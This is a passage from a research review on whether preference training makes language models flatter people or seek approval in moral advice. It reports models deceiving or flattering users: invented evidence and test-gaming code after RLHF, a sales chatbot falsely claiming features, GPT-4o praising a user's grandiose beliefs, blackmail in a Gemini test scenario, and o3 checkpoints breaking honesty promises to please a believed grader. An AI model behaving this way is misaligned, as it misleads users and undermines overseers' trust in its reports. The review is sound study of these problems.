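The preference data suggest that training could produce this manner. In the ELEPHANT analysis by Cheng and colleagues, raters favored indirect language, and Chatbot Arena voters penalized undeserved criticism more than they rewarded undeserved agreement. Both patterns reward a model for not giving offense. But most of those choices came from people judging replies to their own messages, so it remains an assumption that bystanders share their preferences.

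An even-handed reply may also please both groups for different reasons. Cheng and colleagues found that participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and that they read neutral replies as approval. The man who had agreed to invent a job reference for his sister could take a careful discussion of loyalty and honesty as permission, while a stranger might admire its balance. No one could tell from either reaction that the reply had failed to tell him not to lie.

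None of these studies tested how third-party raters respond when only the caution of the advice changes. Researchers could write a committed and a hedged version of the same advice, with the same reasons in both, and have third-party raters choose between them on dilemmas that divide people and on dilemmas that don't. If raters preferred the hedged version even when nearly all of them agreed with the committed version's verdict, they would be rewarding inoffensiveness over what they themselves believed to be right.

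## Comparing the same model before and after preference training

If the approval explanation is right, ratings of a model's moral advice should rise during preference training. The most direct test is to compare checkpoints of the same model from before and after that training. Researchers have made such comparisons for sycophancy, bias toward inaction and opinions on public issues, but none asked people which checkpoint gave better moral advice, so the evidence is indirect.

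### Sycophancy at every checkpoint

For *Don't Blame The Preferences*, researchers at Yale and Duke tested three families of open models: SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. The developers released most of the training data and a checkpoint from each training stage. They used DPO for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, and APO, a related method, for SmolLM3.

The researchers ran three tests on each checkpoint. In SycEval, the model answers a math or medical question and a simulated user argues for a wrong answer, sometimes citing an invented paper. The score is how often the model changes a correct answer to a wrong one. Perez and colleagues devised the second test, in which a user describes their background and beliefs, then asks the model to choose between two positions on politics, philosophy or language technology. The score is how often the model sides with the user, so 50% is neutral. The third test, ELEPHANT,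 checks personal advice for flattery and other ways of protecting a person's self-image.

The table gives the scores in percent. Higher scores mean more sycophancy.

| Test | Model | Base | SFT | Preference-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving way on facts (SycEval) | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 |
| Echoing opinions (Perez) | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 |
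| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 |
| Flattering in advice (ELEPHANT) | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. It lowered the score in four others and left one unchanged, so the average change across all nine is about 0.3 points. In advice, Tülu 3's score rose from 47.5% as a base model to 74.5% after SFT, then fell slightly to 73.7% after preference training. The researchers conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy.

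The base models' advice scores are the least reliable in the table because the researchers scored only between 15% and 48% of the answers. They excluded the rest for being incoherent or ignoring the person's situation. The opinion test has no such filter for coherence, and the base models sided with the user about 72% of the time on that test, before any training on ratings.

The researchers also report that every SFT checkpoint scored at least 92% as high as the preference-trained checkpoint. That percentage understates the effect of preference training because the SFT score includes what the base model would have scored anyway. Tülu 3's opinion score rose by 19.9 points from the base model to the preference-trained one, and preference training added 7.2 of those points, or more than a third.

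The largest late increase was in OLMo 3's opinion score, which rose by another 11.7 points, to 93.5%, during the final round of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. That stage doesn't use human raters, so a model can evidently become more agreeable without anyone rewarding it for agreeing.

### Changes in manner

The averages for advice hide a pattern that fits the approval explanation better. ELEPHANT includes 2,000 Reddit posts in which readers judged the poster to be in the wrong. On these posts, preference training made OLMo 3 more emotionally validating (from 74.0% of replies to 87.6%) and more indirect (from 65.8% to 83.9%). It also made the model less likely to accept the poster's framing of the problem (from 87.7% to 70.5%).

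This is close to the pattern Cheng and colleagues found in preference data, where raters favored validation and indirect language but not acceptance of the person's framing. OLMo 3 seems to have learned to be gentler with people while questioning their accounts more often.

Tülu 3 shows half of this pattern. The share of its replies to the same posts that were indirect rose from 67.2% to 82.8%, but the share that were validating fell from 55.6% to 51.1%. SmolLM3 became less validating and slightly less indirect. The published average for advice excludes the indirectness and framing scores from these posts, so it leaves out two of the largest changes at this stage.

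Even so, SFT changed the models' manner more than preference training did. Among coherent replies to the Reddit posts, OLMo 3's indirectness rose from about 10% to 65% during SFT. These results therefore support the approval explanation only in part, since preference training contributed to the effect in two of the three families but did not produce most of it.

The researchers also asked each model for a one-word verdict on each poster. The SFT checkpoints excused between 82% and 95% of the posters whom readers had blamed. Preference training raised this share slightly for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, to 91% and 99%, but lowered it from 82% to 54% for SmolLM3. A small part of that drop came from replies with no usable verdict. After preference training, OLMo 3 questioned more posters' accounts in its full replies but excused slightly more posters when it had to answer in one word.

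### Tracing sycophancy to the training data

The researchers also looked inside the models to find out where the sycophancy came from. At each layer, a language model represents the text as a long list of numbers. For 450 of the opinion questions, the researchers gave the model one answer that agreed with the user and one that disagreed. They subtracted the numbers for the disagreeing answer from those for the agreeing one, then averaged the differences. The result is a direction in the model's internal space that should correspond to agreeing with the user.

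They tested the direction by adding it to each model's calculations while the model answered 20 new prompts, such as one from a teacher who has told a class that blood is blue inside the body. An AI judge scored the replies for sycophancy from 0 to 100. Adding the direction raised SmolLM3's average from 23.0 to 49.5 and Tülu 3's from 21.5 to 41.8. OLMo 3's average barely changed, from 27.2 to 28.0.

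Finally, they sampled examples from each training dataset, ran them through the model and measured how far the model's internal numbers pointed in this direction. On average, SFT and preference data scored about the same in SmolLM3, preference data scored higher in OLMo 3, and SFT data scored higher in Tülu 3. But the developers had used 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples as preference pairs, and the four highest-scoring datasets in every family were from SFT. The researchers infer that most of the sycophantic examples the models were trained on came from SFT.

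The dataset scores are much weaker evidence than the checkpoint scores. In OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, the datasets that score as most "sycophantic" are mostly math and code. OLMo 3's top dataset consists of school math problems. In a typical example, a beef farmer named Mr. Johnson doubts a news report about the weight of cows and decides to weigh his own herd. The answer works out the averages and contains no flattery. The researchers noticed that high-scoring examples often contain named people and cheerful words such as "glad" and "fun", so the direction used for scoring may partly track those features instead of sycophancy.

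The number of examples also doesn't determine their effect. Preference training teaches a model the difference between two answers, so a small set of pairs can have a large effect if the preferred answers consistently lean one way. In all three families, the preferred answers scored higher on the sycophancy direction than the rejected ones, as the approval explanation predicts, but most of the models' sycophancy scores did not shift the same way after training.

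Another problem with the Tülu 3 tracing is that the order of the datasets depended on which model the direction came from. When the researchers used a direction from the base model instead of the finished one, the order was almost unrelated (a rank correlation of 0.18). They describe the tracing as suggestive, not as proof of cause.

### The bias toward inaction

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, studied the content of moral advice more directly by giving four models and 285 Americans 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems in which self-interest conflicts with the good of a group. As Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, the models favored inaction more strongly than people did, whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule. They also leaned toward answering "no", so rewording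 a question could reverse the advice. The models showed both biases again on everyday dilemmas from Reddit, where the human participants showed neither.

Cheung and colleagues then compared three versions of Meta's Llama 3.1: the base model, the chat version, and Centaur, which other researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Only the chat version had the two biases. Maier told Dolan that "efforts to align the model for chatbot applications" had caused the biases, and that these efforts reflected what the company and its users considered good behavior.

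That is close to the approval explanation, but the experiment can't separate the effects of SFT and preference training. The chat version had been through both, and either could have produced a preference for inaction. Centaur's results rule out only the idea that fine-tuning of any kind would produce this preference.

These biases matter for ratings because raters, who usually see only one wording of a dilemma, can't easily notice them. Advice to leave things as they are can look prudent in that wording, and the rater never learns that the model would have advised the opposite if the question had been phrased the other way around.

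### When a model's opinions are set

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) separated the two stages in *Value Drifts*. They trained four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models themselves and tested them at regular intervals with 550 questions on 11 topics, such as abortion and immigration. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers and agreed with its classifications 92% of the time.

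SFT changed the models' stances quickly, and the direction depended on which of two sets of examples Bhatia and colleagues used. WildChat contains real conversations with ChatGPT, and about 72% of its relevant answers were neutral. Training on it raised the smaller Llama model's probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration by 38 percentage points, with almost all of the increase in the first tenth of training. Alpaca contains machine-written tasks and answers, and 67% of its relevant answers were supportive. Training on it made the same model 15 percentage points more likely to give a supportive answer.

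Bhatia and colleagues then applied preference training using two popular datasets, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. They report that it caused little or no further change, and they attribute a model's expressed values mainly to SFT.

"Little or no" understates some of the changes they measured. They tried three methods of preference training on UltraFeedback and published the changes for three topics. Support for action on climate change rose by 20 points with one method and 27 with another, which is more than Alpaca had shifted answers about immigration. Neutral answers became rarer in all nine combinations of method and topic, by between 5 and 24 points, which is the opposite of what we would expect if preference training mainly taught models to avoid taking sides. However, the ratings in UltraFeedback come from an AI system, so this isn't direct evidence about what human raters reward.

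Bhatia and colleagues suspected that the preference data limited the changes, rather than the training method. In both datasets, the preferred and rejected answers usually took similar stances and differed mostly in length, tone or writing style. To test this, they had another model write a supportive and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 requests, then labeled one side as preferred. With these pairs, DPO raised the smaller Llama model's support on immigration by 53 points when the supportive answers were preferred. When the opposing answers were preferred, DPO moved the model only partway, because it had rarely given opposing answers before DPO. A form of RLHF changed almost nothing in either case, apparently because its penalty for moving away from the SFT model was too strong.

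So preference training can change a model's moral positions, but ordinary preference data contain little that would change them, because the differences they capture are mostly in manner. This fits a version of the approval explanation in which raters shape how a model gives advice and the SFT examples shape what it recommends.

### Approval in the example answers

The most serious objection to these findings is that SFT can also teach a model what raters like. If the example answers come from an assistant already trained partly on human ratings, the new model can learn during SFT to answer in the way raters prefer, which leaves preference training little to add.

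The training data give this objection a good deal of support. Finished models such as GPT-4o wrote most of Tülu 3's SFT examples, and several of SmolLM3's SFT datasets have Qwen3-32B, a finished model from Alibaba, in their names. Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 both used conversations from WildChat. Bhatia and colleagues attribute that dataset's neutral tone to GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. *Don't Blame The Preferences* acknowledges that its method can't detect this kind of influence.

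Tülu 3's SFT data does include two collections of human-written answers, No Robots and OpenAssistant, and both scored below average on the sycophancy direction. We would expect this if the flattery came from AI assistants, but the doubts about the direction apply here too.

Developers can also select examples by their ratings. OpenAI trained davinci-002, one of the GPT-3.5 models, partly on model-written answers that human raters had given top marks. This still counts as SFT, but raters' approval determined which of these answers the model saw.

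A Google DeepMind experiment shows how readily a trait can pass from one model to another in this way. For *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, researchers used SFT to train a Gemini 3 Flash model, which had previously only been pre-trained, on answers to 10,000 requests. When Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers, the Flash model picked up two of Pro's odd habits: doubting that the year was really 2026, and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test scenario. Both habits were much weaker when other companies' models had answered the same requests.

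The team then tried to keep the habits out by removing the relevant examples. Dropping the 734 requests that involved a date had almost no effect on the confusion about the year, but replacing the answers to those requests with another model's answers removed it. A developer who deletes openly flattering answers from an SFT dataset may therefore still get a flattering model.

These habits have nothing to do with pleasing raters, and Google DeepMind did not trace them to preference training. A third trait, expressing distress after repeated criticism, depended more on the requests than on which model answered them. The experiment shows that approval could be transmitted through SFT data, but not that this happened.

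The objection also makes the approval explanation harder to test. The original explanation predicts that a model's ratings rise after preference training. If the approval can come from some other model's preference training, flat ratings no longer count against the explanation. A defender who relies on this objection needs a new prediction, for example that a model whose SFT examples all came from people, and were not selected by ratings, will start out less pleasing and gain more from preference training.

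A second difficulty with the open models is that much of their preference data may not reflect human preferences. The names of OLMo 3's preference datasets include "llm_judged" and "multiturn_self_talk". The name of one of SmolLM3's datasets includes two models of very different sizes, apparently because the larger one wrote the preferred answers and the smaller one the rejected answers. The small changes in sycophancy may show only that this kind of data doesn't make models more sycophantic. Training on the choices of Chatbot Arena's users, who strongly favored agreement when they were morally in the wrong, could have a different effect.

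### Larger models and other measures

The models in these studies are small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Commercial assistants are usually far larger and go through more rounds of preference training. The evidence on larger models comes from Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, which compared the released versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions given only SFT after pre-training.

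The two sets of models behaved very similarly in tests covering ethical dilemmas for AI systems, harmful requests, cheating on programming tasks and 50,000 real user prompts. The team had not expected this result and warned against applying it to other companies' models. The similarity makes the size of the open models less of a concern, but it doesn't show who or what shaped the SFT answers.

A bigger limitation is that all of this evidence concerns sycophancy rather than ratings. Sycophancy is only one way to please a rater, and third-party raters may not like it at all. Preference training could make a model's advice clearer, longer or better organized without changing its sycophancy, and raters might reward that. Conversely, OLMo 3 became more validating toward people in the wrong, and bystanders might have rated it lower for that. The finding that preference training adds little sycophancy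 therefore weakens the version of the approval explanation in which models win people over by flattering them. It is much weaker evidence against the version in which they learn to write in a generally appealing way.

### The experiment that Terwiesch and Meincke proposed

Terwiesch and Meincke proposed testing models that haven't been trained on human feedback. This would provide missing evidence, because later blind comparisons mostly used finished assistants and can't show how people would have rated the same models before preference training.

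The closest comparison comes from Garcia and colleagues, whose raters judged two GPT-3.5 models separately. OpenAI had trained davinci-002 with supervised fine-tuning, and added RLHF for davinci-003. On dilemmas about harming someone personally, only davinci-003 had a significant lead over people. But the difference between the two models' leads was only about 1.6 standard errors, by a rough calculation from the published statistics, and the usual threshold for significance is about 2. Davinci-003 also distinguished between personal and impersonal sacrifices far more consistently from one run to the next (d = 12.1, compared with 2.2), as one would expect if preference training had amplified a leaning that the older model already had.

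This only weakly supports the approval explanation. The SFT examples for davinci-002 already included answers that raters liked, which would narrow any gap, and the two models gave different verdicts as well as different reasons. Raters also knew that some of the answers came from AI, and they identified the source correctly more often with davinci-003 than with davinci-002 (71% versus 64%).

A proper version of the experiment would use the base, SFT and preference-trained checkpoints of one model, such as OLMo 3 or Tülu 3, which anyone can download. Each checkpoint would answer the same letters, all written after the model's training cutoff. Some letters should come from people facing balanced dilemmas and others from people who are clearly in the wrong. The base model needs a few sample letters and replies in its prompt so that it writes a reply and then stops. The other two checkpoints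 should get the same prompt because the samples will affect the style of the replies.

Raters would then choose between two checkpoints' replies without knowing where they came from. They should see some pairs in the original wording and others after an editor has put both replies into the same style. Both kinds of pair are needed. The approval explanation is largely about manner, so editing would remove much of the effect the experiment is meant to detect, but without edited pairs researchers could not tell whether the advice itself had improved.

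The raters should include laypeople and experts in ethics, all judging replies to letters from strangers. If raters preferred the preference-trained replies to the SFT replies in their original wording but not after editing, that would be the best evidence so far for the approval explanation, especially if experts were less impressed than laypeople. If raters still preferred the preference-trained replies after editing, and the experts agreed, preference training would seem to have improved the advice. If raters showed no preference either before or after editing, that would count against the approval explanation, though the objection about SFT data would still apply.

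Researchers could address that objection by using SFT to train two copies of the same base model, one on answers written by people and the other on answers from a popular assistant. Both would then get identical preference training on human choices. If models learn the qualities people rate highly during SFT, the copy trained on the assistant's answers should score higher before preference training, and the other should gain more from it.

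### How many choices it would take

The number of choices depends on how large a lead the experiment has to detect. If a checkpoint's true win rate is p, the number of independent choices needed for an 80% chance of distinguishing it from an even split, at the usual 5% significance level, is about:

n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

For a win rate of 60%, n is about 194, and for 53.7%, GPT-4's win rate over Appiah in the main Wharton experiment, it is about 1,430. These figures apply when raters choose directly between two checkpoints. If raters instead compared each checkpoint with a columnist, detecting a difference between win rates of 60% and 50% would take about 390 choices per checkpoint.

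But the choices are rarely independent, because each rater judges several pairs. If each rater makes ten choices, and any two of them have a correlation of 0.1, the required number of choices rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1, or 1.9. That raises 194 to about 370, and 1,430 to about 2,700.

Repeated dilemmas are a bigger problem. The main Wharton experiment collected 1,060 blind choices on only twenty letters, and results varied so much between letters that these choices gave no more precision than about 200 independent ones. Even an unlimited number of raters judging the same twenty letters would have lowered the standard error only from about 3.5 percentage points to 3.2. To detect a win rate of 53.7% reliably, the researchers would have needed roughly 140 letters with as many choices per letter, or about 7,400 choices in all.

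Experts are harder to recruit, so a study could probably detect only a larger lead among them. Under the same assumptions, a study in which fifty experts each judged ten letters from a pool of a hundred could detect a win rate of 60%. The Wharton team had eleven experts making such choices.

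## What happens when the training signal is pushed harder or comes from an AI grader

Comparing a model before and after preference training shows the effect of one amount of training. It doesn't show whether more training would cause a Goodhart effect, in which the reward keeps rising while the answers get worse. This can happen because the reward model mispredicts what raters like, or because raters misjudge what is good. Participants in the moral-advice studies did like the models' advice, so the approval explanation depends on the second cause, but most of the precise measurements are of the first.

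### The over-optimization curve

Gao and colleagues wanted to measure quality at many points in training, which would have been too expensive with human judges. They instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimized a language model's answers against one of the smaller models and used the gold model to check whether the answers improved.

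They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score, so a larger n means harder optimization. In both cases the gold score rose at first and later fell, although the small reward model's score kept climbing. If d is the square root of the divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed these curves:

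best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b come from fitting the curves to the results. Roughly, a sets how fast quality improves at first, and b sets how quickly the improvement wears off. Under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from results with n up to 1,000, and it still held when they extended n to 60,000.

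Larger reward models and more comparisons made the problem smaller. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model had much the same effect as stopping training earlier. It did not improve the gold-standard score at a given distance from that model, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

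The same curve appears when training does without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4 judging the answers. Correcting for length did not remove the decline.

How far can developers safely go? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tie the limit to the amount of preference data. The best achievable improvement grows roughly in proportion to

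√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the divergence that developers allow. Once K passes log M, further optimization gains nothing and risks a decline. Logarithms grow slowly, so going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the achievable improvement by only about 41%. The formula fitted their experiments closely, with up to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model.

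In their theory, only comparisons relevant to a request help with it. If one comparison in a thousand is relevant to moral dilemmas, a million comparisons support half as much divergence on those dilemmas as they would if all were relevant. A developer who sets the same divergence limit for every kind of request could therefore be over-optimizing moral advice while answers about cooking are still improving. This is an extrapolation, since nobody has measured such a curve for moral advice.

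All these curves use a model in place of human raters, so the downturn shows that a reward model overrated the answers. Lambert describes an experiment by Bai and colleagues that comes closer to human judgment. They split a set of preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimized an assistant against one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other, because the assistant had begun to exploit quirks of the first. But if most raters like gentle advice, that preference would be present in both halves, and this test would not detect it.

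Training can also create a strong habit well before answer quality peaks. In the two-answer example with β = 0.1, raising gentle answers from 50% to 98% produces a divergence of only about 0.6, whereas Gao and colleagues' best-of-n experiments went to about 10. A manner that raters mildly prefer could therefore become almost universal while answer quality was still rising, so the lack of a decline in quality would not refute the approval explanation.

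### Wrong answers that people approve

To find out whether training fools people, researchers need questions that have known answers but are hard to check in the time allowed. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used two tasks. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes each to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a model's program worked, and could run tests on it.

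Wen and colleagues compared each model before and after RLHF. Approval rose in all three of their setups, but correctness barely changed. The last two columns of the table show how often evaluators approved the model's answers to questions it got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval, in points | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
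|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, passing the two easiest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models had made up evidence before RLHF, but less convincingly. In one case, the trained model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with an invented quotation full of dollar figures, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree. In the programming task, the trained model wrote tangled programs that passed the few tests the students thought of. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so they weren't being careless.

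*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reports serious faults in the code behind this result, which otherwise looks like the evidence the approval explanation needs. The training program had cut the passages so short that, in a check using GPT-4o, 86% to 88% of the examples lacked enough information to settle the question. The reward models were never given the passages, so the reward could only favor arguments that sounded right, and the model being trained had little chance to learn to answer correctly.

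Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training run that used Chatbot Arena votes, but with a newer Llama model, the missing text restored, and the model allowed to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed the text again but kept the newer model, it learned very little, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The original study's first author told them that the passages had been deliberately withheld from the reward model because human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story.

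The replication covered one of the three setups and did not include new human evaluators. Wen and colleagues' finding that people approved more wrong answers from these models still holds, but it is now weak evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such models. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. They doubt only that this experiment shows how often models mislead people as a result.

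The two studies suggest that the effect of training depends a great deal on whether the grader can check the truth. When the passage was available, giving a correct answer was an effective way to sound correct. Moral advice falls somewhere between the two cases, because raters can check only some of it. Anyone who reads the letter about the sister can see that the reference would be a lie. But most letters give one side of a quarrel, and raters can't ask the other person for theirs, so they may prefer a reply that sounds fair to both people even if it isn't.

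### Judging advice after the outcome

Raters might make fewer mistakes if they knew how the advice turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* with chatbots that advise shoppers. The chatbot had access to the features of three products, such as televisions, and the shopper had to rely on what it reported. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, played both the shopper and the rater. It compared the service of two chatbots either right after the conversation or after learning whether the purchase met the shopper's needs.

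Liang and colleagues also scored the outcome: −1 for buying a product without the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product, depending on how its price compared with the cheapest suitable one. When the chatbot was trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while the average outcome fell below zero, so shoppers would on average have done better to buy nothing. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution, when none did. When it was trained on ratings made in hindsight, satisfaction and outcomes both rose.

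Liang and colleagues' method, hindsight simulation, works because a chatbot can change what a shopper expects from a television but not what the television can do. A model predicts how the purchase turns out, so no real shopper has to make a bad one. Liang and colleagues argue the prediction need not be perfect, as long as the chatbot's sales talk can't influence it. In an online study with real participants, training with hindsight simulation improved both satisfaction and outcomes.

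Approval rose while what it was meant to measure fell, a clear example of Goodhart's law. But the raters used in training were simulated, and the immediate ratings came from a shopper who had no independent way to check the chatbot's claims. A model has less room to mislead when it gives advice about a dilemma the reader fully understands.

Hindsight would help people rate some moral advice. A man who told his sister the truth could say a year later whether they are still speaking, and a rater who knew that might judge blunt advice more favorably. But a good outcome for the advice seeker does not make the advice right. If the man gives his sister a false reference, she gets the job and nobody finds out, he may be delighted with the reply that let him go ahead, while the applicant who lost the job is never asked to rate it.

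### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something like the immediate-rating problem appeared in a public product in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o extremely sycophantic. Lambert gives the example of a user who said they felt like both a "god" and a "prophet". The model called this "incredibly powerful" and encouraged it. OpenAI withdrew the update and published a post-mortem.

Lambert explains that preference data can reinforce such behavior if they reward supportiveness or confidence too much and accuracy too little. The important difference that Chandna and colleagues see between feedback from users and feedback from paid annotators matters more for moral advice. They accept that optimizing for approval has led deployed systems to mislead people, but they attribute this to feedback from users.

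The episode therefore supports the claim that a popular assistant can become a flatterer. It is much weaker evidence about why strangers prefer a model's advice in blind studies. A stranger reading the exchange about the prophet would be unlikely to admire the reply. The update also cannot explain the Wharton results, which came from a much earlier model. If anything, the withdrawal shows that developers sometimes reject a model for being too agreeable, which limits how far they optimize for approval.

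### When the grader is a model

The approval explanation was developed for models that learned from human raters. In newer training, another model often grades the responses. Lambert puts the price of one human comparison at a dollar or more as of 2026, and sometimes over ten dollars per request, while a comparison by a model costs less than a cent.

Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI in 2022 and has continued to use it for its Claude models. It was the first well-documented large-scale version of training with an AI grader. People write a list of principles, called a constitution. A model then answers requests, criticizes its own answers in light of a principle and revises them, and the revised answers become SFT examples. For preference training, a model compares two answers against principles from the list and chooses the one that follows them better. Training then proceeds as in RLHF,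 with the model's choices in place of people's.

Anthropic has since updated its constitution. OpenAI publishes a comparable document, the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. According to Lambert, OpenAI has also trained reasoning models such as o1 with deliberative alignment, in which the model refers to written safety and behavior policies. With these methods, developers at both companies write down what they want in advance instead of leaving a reward model to infer it from thousands of choices.

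Rubrics are more specific because each one lists weighted criteria for a single request. A model usually writes the rubric. A grading model then checks which criteria an answer meets, and reinforcement learning favors answers with high total scores. Developers use rubrics where no program can verify the answer, so moral advice is an obvious candidate.

Here are two invented rubrics for the letter about the sister. Answer A told the man that the false reference would be wrong, and answer B was kind and gave no verdict.

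| Criterion | Met by | Weight in a candor rubric | Weight in a support rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says plainly that the reference would be wrong | A | 5 | 1 |
| Names someone the lie could hurt | A | 3 | 1 |
| Acknowledges his care for his sister | B | 1 | 5 |
| Avoids judging him | B | 1 | 3 |

Answer A wins 8 to 2 under the candor rubric and loses 2 to 8 under the support rubric. Both rubrics use the same criteria, so what the model learns depends on how each rubric weights them.

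Lambert's rule of thumb is that human feedback is noisy but has little bias, while AI feedback has little noise but more bias. Because an AI grader is more consistent, its bias has a larger effect on training. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer B, but an AI grader with the support rubric picks it 95% of the time. The reward gap is then about 2.9 instead of 0.41. With β = 0.5 and a model that starts out equally likely to give either answer, training on people's choices would raise the share of answers like B to 69%, compared with more than 99% for training on the grader's choices.

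### Rubrics that reward agreement

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether well-meant rubrics can make a model sycophantic. They began with 3,602 values that other researchers had catalogued from real conversations with AI. They picked 20 of these, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an AI grader favor sycophantic answers. Claude Opus then wrote the rubrics. The instructions never mentioned sycophancy, but the social harmony rubric rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

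Each value also had a second rubric that stressed its opposite. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a separate copy of a small Llama model (3 billion parameters) on each of the 40 rubrics. After 1,000 steps, the models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately with 39.88% of the test messages, while the models trained to suppress them did so with 36.93%. The gap of 2.95 percentage points is small, but it was in the same direction for all 20 values. It was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points.

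The gap also grew with training, from 0.34 points at step 10 to 1.07 at step 250 and 1.66 at step 500. It had not leveled off when training ended. A model trained with a neutral grader reached 37.89%, so about two thirds of the final gap came from the rubrics that stressed the values, and the rest came from the rubrics that suppressed them.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues had chosen these values to make an effect likely. With 20 values picked at random, some gaps were positive and others negative. The experiment therefore shows that a rubric can indirectly reward agreement and that optimization will then increase it, but not how often this happens in commercial training. No people rated the resulting models, so we can't tell whether they would have preferred the extra agreement.

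### A model that grades its own moral arguments

The experiment closest to moral advice produced nearly the opposite style. For *Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026), researchers at Google DeepMind extracted 156 dilemmas from classic novels, such as *Les Misérables*, and used a logic program to check that no action could satisfy both duties in a dilemma. For each dilemma, a small Gemma model wrote eight arguments at a time, each from an assigned ethical theory. The same model then compared the arguments in pairs and was trained to write more like the winners in style and content.

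The grader's preferences were close to people's. On 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had rated, it gave a consistent preference for about two thirds of them. Of those preferences, 78.5% matched the human ones, rising to 93.3% where people strongly favored one argument. If preferring the arguments people prefer were enough, training on this grader's choices should have improved the model's moral judgment.

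The training mostly made the model more decisive. Its answers used "must" and "should" far more often. Swapping the order of the options in ambiguous dilemmas changed the model's verdict in 6.6% of cases, down from 14.3%. By the model's own scoring, the share of replies to personal advice posts that were hedged or indirect fell from 25.5% to 6.2%.

The model's judgment did not improve. It sided with whichever person was telling the story about as often as before (44.0% of the time, down from 45.3%), and it accepted the user's framing of a problem slightly more often (7.5%, up from 5.2%). Its accuracy at identifying the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts uses the premise that takes the least effort to find, the one in the user's message.

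This result comes closest to showing a Goodhart effect in moral reasoning itself. But the score on the fables fell by only about three points, and recognizing the moral of a fable is a narrow test. Each version of the training ran only once. No people rated the trained model's arguments, and some raters might find its new certainty off-putting.

The result still matters for the approval explanation, which predicts that models trained with different raters will give different advice. Human raters in several datasets favored validation and indirect language, while training with this grader, which compared arguments for quality, removed the hedging. An AI-graded model may therefore give blunt advice because its grader rewarded bluntness, not because it stopped optimizing for approval.

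### Models that act on beliefs about the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that was aimed at improving its abilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. For the other, the documents swapped these preferences. The researchers then gave both copies a programming task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

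An earlier checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time if the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 24% if they described one that rewards honesty. For a late checkpoint the figures were 87% and 9%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78 as training went on. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in non-moral choices of programming style. When the documents set users against developers and didn't mention a grader, behavior changed comparatively little over training.

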